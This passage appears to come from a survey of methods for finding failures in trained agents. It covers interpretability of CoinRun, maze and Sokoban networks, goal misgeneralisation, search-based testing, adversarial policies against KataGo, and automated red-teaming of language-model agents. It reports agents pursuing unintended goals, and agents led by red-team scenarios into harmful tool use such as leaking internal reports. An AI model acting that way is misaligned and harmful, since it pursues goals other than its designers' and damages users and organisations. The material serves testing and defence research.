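| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
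|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were precise. Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into saws but didn't affect its other skills. Enemies can turn round, which may partly explain the rise in collisions with right-moving enemies in the third row.

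As the last row shows, an agent that couldn't see saws at all would lose 32 per cent of levels to them. The edit produced only about two-fifths of the increase that this blindness would cause, and repeating the procedure raised that to around half before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network evidently had other ways to detect a saw, so an agent may still get through a level designed to fool the one detector a tester has found.

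### The diversity hypothesis

The same study proposed a diversity hypothesis to explain why some features are readable. Under this hypothesis, a network tends to develop features that people can interpret if and only if its training is varied enough in the relevant respect. CoinRun changes the layout of objects in every level, and the readable features were about objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules of motion, and the layers that dealt with those were hard to interpret.

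The researchers reasoned that a network trained on little variety can memorise, so it doesn't need features that apply to new cases. When they trained an agent on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how much time was left, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. They then trained two agents for each of seven different numbers of levels, and two researchers independently judged how interpretable each agent's eight main features were. The table shows averages over the two agents, and the last column also averages over the two judges.

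| Levels in training | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the judging was rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the value curve, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers called the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

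If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for anyone who wants to build tests from features, because the agents with readable features are the ones that already cope well with new levels. The agent trained on 100 levels has many weaknesses but almost no readable features. However, defeating it doesn't require interpretability, since it loses more than a third of ordinary new levels.

Lack of variety may also explain why feature visualisation, another common tool, failed on the CoinRun network. The method starts from random noise and changes the picture step by step to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. On networks trained on photographs this often produces recognisable shapes, but here it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer except the first. The researchers tried jittering the picture between steps, penalising extreme colours, choosing other objectives and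 retraining on more varied graphics, but nothing noticeably helped. They believe the network identifies objects by small arrangements of pixels, which works on real game screens but gives unpredictable results on the strange pictures that optimisation passes through. So they had to rely on real frames, which can't show how a detector would respond to an object that the game never draws.

### The coin in the wrong place

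While discussing some odd attribution scores, the CoinRun researchers noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network could split the credit between them in many ways. They came close to finding a much bigger failure, because this raises the question of what an agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated goal misgeneralisation by experiment. This is when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. The agents trained on a later version of CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end, and were then tested on levels with the coin in a random place. They often ran past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result and found that a little variety in training prevented it.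 An agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level could find them anywhere.

Researchers found this weakness by moving an object and watching the agents, without looking inside a network. The coin detector might even have misled a tester, because a network whose value estimate rises when it sees a coin seems to be pursuing coins. These agents were different from the one in the 2020 study, so it's uncertain whether that one would also have run past the coin. Still, this is the most serious weakness anyone has reported in agents trained on this game.

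### The maze agent and its cheese

The same 2021 work trained agents to find cheese in mazes, and these had a similar problem. For one agent, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five corner during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the top right instead. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) investigates why.

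They first studied the agent's behaviour. Many mazes have a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner split. In about 5,000 such mazes the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be 71.4 per cent accurate. A regression on three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4 per cent. The agent is less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese is far from the corner, when it is many steps from the decision square, and even when it is far from that square in a straight line. The last effect is odd because the agent can see the whole maze and has to walk around the walls.

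The network has 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. An earlier post on the same project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes how one of the researchers looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. Moving the cheese to the left moved the positive values with it. Ten other channels did something similar.

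To test whether these eleven channels carry the cheese's location and little else, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from a different maze. If they do, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise should make the agent act as though the cheese had moved. In 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of cases with the cheese in the same place and in 40 per cent with it elsewhere. They also averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. The average change was 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 1.26 per cent with it elsewhere, compared with 0.60 and 0.54 per cent for eleven channels chosen at random. So the channels pass on the cheese's location, but they also carry something else that affects behaviour.

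The researchers could also steer the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer, in channel 55, to a large positive value. The agent would often walk to the corresponding spot in the maze. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gives to each correct move along the only direct path to a target:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

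where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the right move at step $i$ of a path $t$ steps long. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese in them, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so, as with the buzzsaws, the network had further ways to track the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

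### Where the maze agent goes wrong

The agent detects cheese outside the top-right corner, since channel 55 marks it in other parts of the maze too. When the researchers copied in activations that put the cheese near that corner, the agent went there, but it tended to ignore copied locations far from the corner, as it does with real cheese. Its failure to reach the cheese therefore seems to come from how later layers use the location.

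*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which determined whether the way to the cheese led up or to the right. Channel 121 differed greatly between them, and in other mazes too a high total activation meant "go up". When the cheese was in the training corner, this was almost always the correct direction. When the cheese was elsewhere, the channel often pointed to the top right corner, and the agent still went up about 95 per cent of the time. Channel 73 did the same for "go right". When it was high at a decision square and the cheese lay outside the corner, the agent went right in 98 per cent of mazes, although the cheese was the other way in about two-thirds of those.

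This led the author to predict that channel 121 would mostly do harm in mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, because the agent rarely needs to go up in them. The author generated 1,000 such mazes to test this. The original agent found the cheese in 40 per cent of them, and the agent with the channel set to zero found it in 52 per cent. That is a real improvement, but the edited agent still failed nearly half the time, and the experiment didn't test whether setting a different channel to zero would help as much.

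This is close to a feature-guided test, because the author chose the mazes for what the channel would do in them. But researchers already knew that the agent failed when the cheese was far from the top right, so the channel explained part of a known failure. Mini and colleagues had also used only distances that a person could measure on the maze itself to predict where the agent would fail.

### How the Sokoban network plans

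In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network that researchers have studied most has three layers, which it runs through three times for each move. Each layer has a memory, a hidden state of 32 numbers for every square of the board, which it passes on to the next move. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes.

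Two groups first used probes to show that a recurrent network that plays Sokoban plans ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found plans in the network's activations, showed that changing these plans changed the agent's behaviour, and suggested that the agent searches from both ends of the problem at once. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a probe that could predict over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but these represented the agent's next moves less accurately than the network's single channels did.

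*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account, reading the plan directly from the network's channels. A path channel stands for a direction. For example, if a channel for pushing boxes right is active on a square, the plan is to push a box right from that square when it gets there. Of the 96 channels, 20 describe the movement of boxes, 10 describe the movement of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the plan can include pushing one box right across a square now and another box down across it later.

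When the researchers stopped these 59 channels from carrying information between moves, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6 per cent. Blocking the other 37 channels in the same way lowered the rate by 10.5 per cent, and blocking a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. When the researchers wrote a different move into the box and agent channels, the agent took that move 88 per cent of the time.

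The plan grows through the network's convolutional weights. One of the four gates that update the hidden state is

$$o_d^n = \tanh\big(W_e^d * e_t + W_1^d * h_{d-1}^n + W_2^d * h_d^{n-1} + b\big)$$

where $e_t$ is the encoded picture of the board, $h_{d-1}^n$ is the hidden state of the layer below, $h_d^{n-1}$ is the same layer's hidden state from the previous pass, and $*$ is a convolution. The first term starts short pieces of path next to boxes and targets. The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ contain what the paper calls plan extension kernels, small filters that copy activity from a square to its neighbour. In the "push right" channel, one kernel extends the path to the right from a box, and another extends it to the left from a target. Weaker kernels connect one direction to another and allow the path to turn.

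Two more mechanisms prune the plan. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along a dead-end path, erasing it in a form of backtracking. The short-term channels for different directions also suppress one another on the same square, so only the strongest stays active. When a box had two equally good routes to its target, a slight initial difference was enough for one to eliminate the other. After the researchers removed the suppressing connections, both routes stayed active.

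### One level, step by step

The paper follows the network through a level of 20 by 20 squares with one box, one target and a tempting dead end.

1. The network starts a path forwards from the box and another backwards from the target.
2. The backward path reaches a junction where it can go straight up or turn left. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so the upward path wins and suppresses the other.
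3. The upward path hits a wall, turns, and runs on until it hits a second wall.
4. The second wall produces a strong negative activation. It spreads back along the path and weakens the upward choice at the junction.
5. The other direction at the junction becomes active. The backward path follows it, meets the path from the box, and completes a correct plan.

To check the fourth step, the researchers made the negative activation at the second wall positive. The network then stopped backtracking and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this in 512 ordinary levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to disappear next to a negative square. The change preserved that part of the plan in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 49 per cent for short-term ones. The lower figure is plausible because short-term channels also go negative when another direction suppresses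 them.

### Levels that are too long

The network fails to solve the same level on a board of 30 by 30 or 40 by 40 squares. It also fails on a simpler design, where the agent has to move boxes from the left side to targets on the right through zig-zag lanes. These levels are long but contain no trick. The network solves them up to 15 by 15 squares and fails from 16 by 16 onwards.

The network fails on large levels because activity in its path channels fades as the path gets longer. On the largest board, the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares. Training had only required short plans. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 by 40. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, if each square passed on 90 per cent of its activity to the next, about a fifth would be left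 after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would turn the loss at each square into a slight gain.

With a larger factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 by 40 dead-end level got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic, presumably because wrong paths had become too strong to erase. The paper's main text, however, gives 1.4 as the factor that solves a 40 by 40 level, so it seems that either the best value varies or one of the figures is wrong. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than strengthening all the weights that maintain the hidden state. That is a little surprising if the path channels do most of the planning, and it suggests that the unexplained channels help on long levels.

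The repair is good evidence for the explanation, but Taufeeque and colleagues had already reported the zig-zag failure in 2024, as a stress test, before anyone had worked out the kernels. They had also found that extra time to think didn't help there, although it usually does. On medium-difficulty levels, six idle steps at the start raise the success rate from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. Fading explains the difference, because more time makes no difference if the plan fades out at a certain length. The enlarged dead-end levels seem to be new in the 2025 paper, but it presents the agent's failure on them first and then gives fading as the reason, so they are not a clear case of a successful prediction.

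These levels may also be unfair tests. The original network cannot play on a board larger than 10 by 10, because its final layers accept only that size. The researchers replaced those layers with a small probe that reads the next move from the hidden state and agrees with the original about 78 per cent of the time. The probe probably did not cause the failures, since scaling weights outside the probe fixed them. Even so, the agent that fails at 16 by 16 is a modified version of the original.

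### The longer of two paths

In Sokoban, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually does. But its path channels don't measure length. All paths grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one normally connects first and suppresses the longer one. The mechanism also implies that a longer path with a head start should be able to suppress a shorter one, which few people would have guessed from watching the agent play.

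Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Before the first move, they wrote both routes into the network's hidden state, leaving two squares out of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had stronger activation when completed because it had grown in a straight line. When they left three squares out of the longer route and two out of the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

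This is the clearest example in the three studies of someone predicting a new error from a mechanism. Random search would have a hard time finding it, because no ordinary level starts the agent with a half-finished plan in its memory. The researchers therefore had to change the agent's internal state as well as the level, so this isn't quite a feature-guided test. The error is also mild, since the box still reaches its target. A natural follow-up would leave the hidden state alone and use a level with a long, straight route and a slightly shorter, winding one. The kernels for turning are weaker than those for going straight, so the agent might still choose the longer route.

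Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels, so a level that exploits these might work on all of them. But 21 of the original network's channels are still unlabelled, and some of its behaviour is unexplained. Moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes makes the agent choose a worse plan. Such levels would fit on an ordinary board and need no changes to the network, but nobody can yet predict which ones they are.

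## The case for searching first and explaining afterwards

A small change to a Sokoban level can make the network plan worse, and nobody can yet predict which changes will do it. A search can find those levels without a theory of the network, using only a way to produce levels and a way to score the agent. It also looks for failure directly, whereas a tester who starts from a detector may fool it without changing what the agent does, as happened with the false coin on CoinRun.

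Searching first has also uncovered one of the most striking known weaknesses in a strong agent. A search found a style of play that beats superhuman Go programs but loses to human amateurs, and people worked out afterwards why the programs failed.

### How many trials random search needs

If an agent fails on a fraction $p$ of the cases that a tester draws, and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ trials is

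$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The CoinRun agent lost about one level in 200, so its failure rate $p$ was about 0.005, and a tester needs about 600 random levels for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a loss. If an agent fails one time in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials for the same chance. For small $p$, the number of trials needed is close to $3/p$. An agent that passes 600 random tests in a row may therefore still fail one time in 200.

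Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested five agents that had to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Training took just under 300,000 episodes, and a tester who ran that many random tests on the median agent would still have more than a 5 per cent chance of never seeing a fall.

Extra trials don't help if the distribution never contains the failure. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, no number of random levels will reveal that the agent runs past a coin placed elsewhere, so somebody has to think of moving it. This limits every kind of search, because a program can only search the space a person gives it. Still, it's usually easier to list what can vary in a level than to guess which variation will matter.

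### Predicting where the agent will fail

To find rare failures faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the chance that the agent fails from a given starting condition, such as the shape of a racing track or the humanoid's first pose. This failure predictor does not use the agent's activations. The tester draws a batch of starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with a new batch until the agent fails.

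The predictor needs failures to learn from, and a good agent almost never fails. The predictor was therefore also trained on failures by earlier versions of the agent, which the training run had already recorded. Those versions failed much more often, usually in related ways. The predictor takes the stage of training as an extra input, so it can learn which starting conditions are hard from the weaker versions and apply that to the final agent.

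| Method | Driving: episodes to find a crash | Humanoid: episodes to find a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

These are medians over five agents in each task. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, rerunning every start that had caused a failure during training, took a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starts but still failed on others.

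The predictor can also help to estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use. The tester draws ordinary starting conditions but keeps each one only with probability $f(x)^\alpha$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted risk and $\alpha$ is about one half. After $T$ runs, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{f(x_t)^{\alpha}}$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if run $t$ failed and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the average of $f(x)^\alpha$ over ordinary starts. Dividing by $f(x_t)^\alpha$ corrects for the fact that the tester chose risky starts on purpose. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, the humanoid needed 15,000 runs with this method and 510,000 with random sampling.

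A feature-guided test doesn't give such a number, because the tester doesn't know how often something like the painted curve appears in ordinary use.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the final agent fails in ways similar to its weaker versions. If a weakness appears only once the agent is skilled, the early records contain no examples of it.

### Building environments to defeat the agent

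Other researchers have searched over the environment itself. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues worried that a high average score can hide settings in which an agent fails, so in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* they searched for the settings in which maze-navigating agents did worst.

A search for the worst maze will favor one with no way through. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) points out that a generator trained only to lower the agent's score learns to wall off the goal. Failing in such a maze doesn't show that the agent is brittle. Purely random walls have the opposite problem, since they seldom form anything like a maze.

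Their solution was to add a second agent, the antagonist, that plays the same mazes as the agent under training, which they call the protagonist. The generator's goal is to maximise regret, the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $\theta$ is the layout, $\pi^A$ and $\pi^P$ are the policies of the antagonist and the protagonist, and $U^\theta$ is the score that a policy gets on that layout. The method, called PAIRED, repeats four steps:

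1. The generator builds a maze.
2. Both agents play it several times.
3. The program computes the regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The generator and the antagonist train to raise the regret, and the protagonist trains to lower it.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), a follow-up that tries to make this training more reliable, describes the maze game. In one version, the generator gets 25 steps to place walls on a 13 by 13 grid and then chooses the start and the goal. An agent that arrives after $T$ steps scores $1 - T/250$, and one that never arrives scores 0. If the goal is walled off, both agents score 0, so the regret is 0 and the generator gains nothing. If both walk straight to the goal, the regret is close to 0. But if the antagonist arrives in 50 steps and the protagonist never does, the regret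 is 0.8. The generator therefore learns to build mazes that are hard but possible, and the antagonist's run shows that the maze can be solved.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that the policy with the smallest maximum regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do so and every outcome is clearly a success or clearly a failure. In their experiments, agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with random or purely hostile generators.

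The method was designed for training. To use it as a test, one would presumably freeze the protagonist and train only the other two. The test would then miss any maze that neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve, because the regret there is 0 even if a better player could solve it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, applied the same objective to agents that learn the wrong goal. It might help with the coin because, on a level with the coin halfway along, an antagonist that goes for coins scores and a protagonist that runs to the end doesn't. The regret on that level is high, so training pushes the generator to build more levels like it. The generator can do this only if the developers let it move the coin.

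### Gradient attacks on the agent's observations

With white-box access, a tester can use derivatives instead of trial and error. The simplest gradient attack changes the picture $x$ that reaches the network in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x J(x, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x, y) \rVert}$$

For an agent, $y$ is the action it would normally take, $J$ is a loss that grows as that action becomes less likely, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change. The derivative gives the direction to shift every pixel so that the probability of the usual action falls fastest. Other versions look for the smallest shift that changes the action.

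This works because the network is a smooth function from pixels to action probabilities. The environment usually isn't. In the earlier notation, $s_{t+1} = E_\mu(s_t, a_t)$, the effect of the settings $\mu$ on the next state is

$$\frac{d s_{t+1}}{d\mu} = \frac{\partial E_\mu}{\partial \mu} + \frac{\partial E_\mu}{\partial s_t}\frac{d s_t}{d\mu} + \frac{\partial E_\mu}{\partial a_t}\frac{d a_t}{d\mu}$$

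and a tester needs every term, at every step of the game. In practice most of them don't exist. The action is a choice from a short list, so a slightly wider pit either leaves it alone or switches it from running to jumping, with nothing in between. The figure either touches a saw or misses it. A game engine or a website also returns only the next screen, without derivatives.

*Learning to Design Games* (2017) describes a generator that arranges the walls of a maze so that the agent needs as many steps as possible. Ordinary walls make the environment discontinuous, so the paper also tries soft walls, which avoid this by blocking the agent with a probability that can change gradually. Few real environments allow this substitution, so most gradient attacks on agents alter what the agent observes, while generators such as PAIRED learn from scores alone.

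Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, used gradient attacks to study agents that play Atari games. The aim was to find high-sensitivity directions, meaning small changes to the picture that greatly reduce the agent's score when random noise of the same size hardly affects it. Korkmaz computed such a direction from a single frame and added it to every frame of another episode. The study measured the damage as

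$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\min}}$$

where $\text{Score}_{\max}$ is the agent's normal score, $\text{Score}_{\text{set}}$ is its score under attack, and $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is what it gets by always taking the worst action. An impact of 100 per cent means that the agent might as well have tried to lose.

| Game under attack | Direction from the same game | Direction from a different game | Random noise |
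|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 76.4% | 49.6% | 7.8% |
| RoadRunner | 96.1% | 81.6% | 2.7% |
| JamesBond | 61.2% | 91.0% | 3.8% |
| CrazyClimber | 98.0% | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| TimePilot | 51.7% | 31.2% | 3.1% |
| Pong | 100.0% | 94.6% | 4.5% |

A pattern computed from one game ruins play in another, which is surprising because the agent, graphics and rules all differ. Korkmaz concludes that agents learn similar fragile features from these environments. But the result depends on the attack. The table shows results for a method that favours changing few pixels. With a more common method, directions from a different game had an impact of only 2.2 per cent in BankHeist and 3.6 per cent in CrazyClimber, no more than noise. Each average also covers only ten episodes.

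JamesBond is the most informative case for anyone who tests agents, because it suggests that an agent can recover more easily from scattered mistakes than from repeating the same one. When the attack computed a new direction for every frame, the impact was just 9.8 per cent, although each change suited its own frame. The single fixed direction did far more harm because it kept pushing the agent towards the same action, so the agent could no longer jump far enough to clear obstacles.

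Agents trained adversarially, with attacks added to their training data, were still vulnerable. Directions computed from ordinary agents in the same game had an impact of 39.7 per cent in RoadRunner, 75.8 per cent in BankHeist and 100 per cent in Pong. A later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), combined the gradients from many frames to find the one direction that best fits them all. It found that robust training leaves agents with separate unstable directions that fluctuate much more over time. The two findings are compatible because a direction can hurt an agent even if the agent is more sensitive to another one.

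These patterns don't look like anything, so a tester who started from detectors they could name would not have proposed them. This supports using search to find weaknesses, but the tests are less realistic than a painted curve, because somebody has to add the same faint pattern to every frame and no arrangement of the game's objects would produce it.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

A learned opponent avoids both problems because it needs no derivatives and makes only legal moves. The best example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates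 the chance of winning, and the program explores possible continuations before it plays. The number of visits per move measures how much it explores.

The researchers allowed themselves what they call gray-box access. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see its outputs, but their adversary couldn't use the weights or gradients, and it didn't read the activations. They trained it as follows:

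1. The adversary starts with random weights. This makes it more likely to stumble on odd weaknesses than to become a better Go player.
2. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it looks ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A normal Go program would assume that its opponent thinks as it does.
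4. It begins against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or to one that explores more.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed as if it had won, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it.

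This was arguably a quirk of the rules, and it was easy to fix. The researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. So they trained another adversary against the patched program.

This second adversary found the cyclic attack. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

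| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on good home hardware and still loses most of its games against the adversary. The adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting something specific to KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

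The weakness extends to two other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start.

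Wang and colleagues also tried several simple hand-written attacks, and none worked well against the patched program. People had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, apparently without exploiting the weakness.

### Three defences and what beat them

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with rings to its training. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from such positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against new adversaries.

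One defence alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The other defence changed the type of network. KataGo and the other programs known to have the weakness seem to use convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring points. The researchers instead trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At its strongest settings, this program played at about the level of top professionals.

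| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
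| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. A group that KataGo had all but captured then comes back to life. The attack worked less well when KataGo explored more. On *Positional adversarial training*, a web page by the same researchers, their Go expert reports winning this way when KataGo played without any real exploration, but failing in several attempts when it used 256 and 512 visits.

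The defences had some effect. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. Every defended version learned to beat the attacks it had trained on, nearly always with little effort, but didn't learn to beat the next attack. The vision transformer even lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

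### Breaking the ring

No one explained the attack until after it was public. David Wu, who created KataGo, then proposed in an online discussion that the network miscounts liberties. In a convolutional network, each point can pass information only to its neighbours at each layer. The network could count a group's liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone and adding them up. This works if the group branches like a tree, but if it forms a large ring, the subtotals can travel round it and get counted again, making the group look safer than it is.

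To test whether the ring mattered, Wu edited positions that KataGo had misjudged, breaking the ring but keeping the rest of the situation, including the trapped group inside. The misjudgement disappeared across many positions. This is the same kind of control as painting out the yellow curve, and it gives good evidence that the ring causes the error. It is weaker evidence for the counting explanation, which Wu put forward with a little over 70 per cent confidence.

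Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by one stone, so that the ring is complete in one and open in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. They didn't ablate these channels, so the channels may only reflect an error that arises elsewhere.

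The vision transformer makes the same mistake even though it doesn't depend on passing messages between neighbours, which counts against that part of the theory. The other part of the explanation, that large rings are rare, may still hold. Wu estimated that they matter in fewer than one natural game in 1,000, so a network gains little by learning to handle them. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and both sides share the same blind spot.

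Reading KataGo's detectors might not have revealed this weakness. Tseng and colleagues describe it as a feature that the network fails to represent, and a missing detector is hard to notice among those that exist. A very skilled researcher might have found the liberty counter and asked what it would do with a ring. But in the discussion where Wu set out the theory, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network said that one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting and had not got very far.

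### Searching for failures in language-model agents

Agents that run on language models can face far more environments than a Go program can, and most testers see only the agents' inputs and outputs. Recent methods therefore have one language model write scenarios, run the agent in them, and use the outcome to decide what to try next. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulation of 30 online services with 914 tools in total. A program first maps which tools can follow which others, then samples paths through the map. A language model turns each path into a harmless user request, set in circumstances where a careless agent could do damage, for example by sending an internal report outside the company.

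Four agents each went through 250 scenarios. On average, 19.2 per cent of the scenarios led to harm, ranging from 7.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6 per cent for GLM-5.2. Two earlier methods, STAC from 2025 and TRACE from 2026, averaged 10.5 and 2.7 per cent in the same world. Feedback also raised the rate, with variations on paths that had already caused harm leading to harm 27.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 per cent for randomly sampled paths.

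The rates depend heavily on how harm is judged. Jung and colleagues counted a scenario only if two language models agreed that it had caused harm, and requiring just one of them to find harm would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points. They also ran each configuration only once. Even so, they didn't need to know how the four agents work internally.

### Finding the same exploit repeatedly

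A common complaint about search is that it keeps returning the same exploit, and in Go this was largely true. All the adversaries from the nine rounds used a ring. Its size, its position and the stones inside it varied, but a human player would hardly notice the differences. Once an adversary has found one way to win, its training does little to push it towards another.

Researchers can steer a search towards a different attack, but not reliably. After the pass exploit was patched, the search found the cyclic attack. When the search started from an early version of the adversary that had not yet settled on rings, it found the gift attack. But when Tseng and colleagues used the same early version against the program from the nine rounds, the adversary learned to build rings again.

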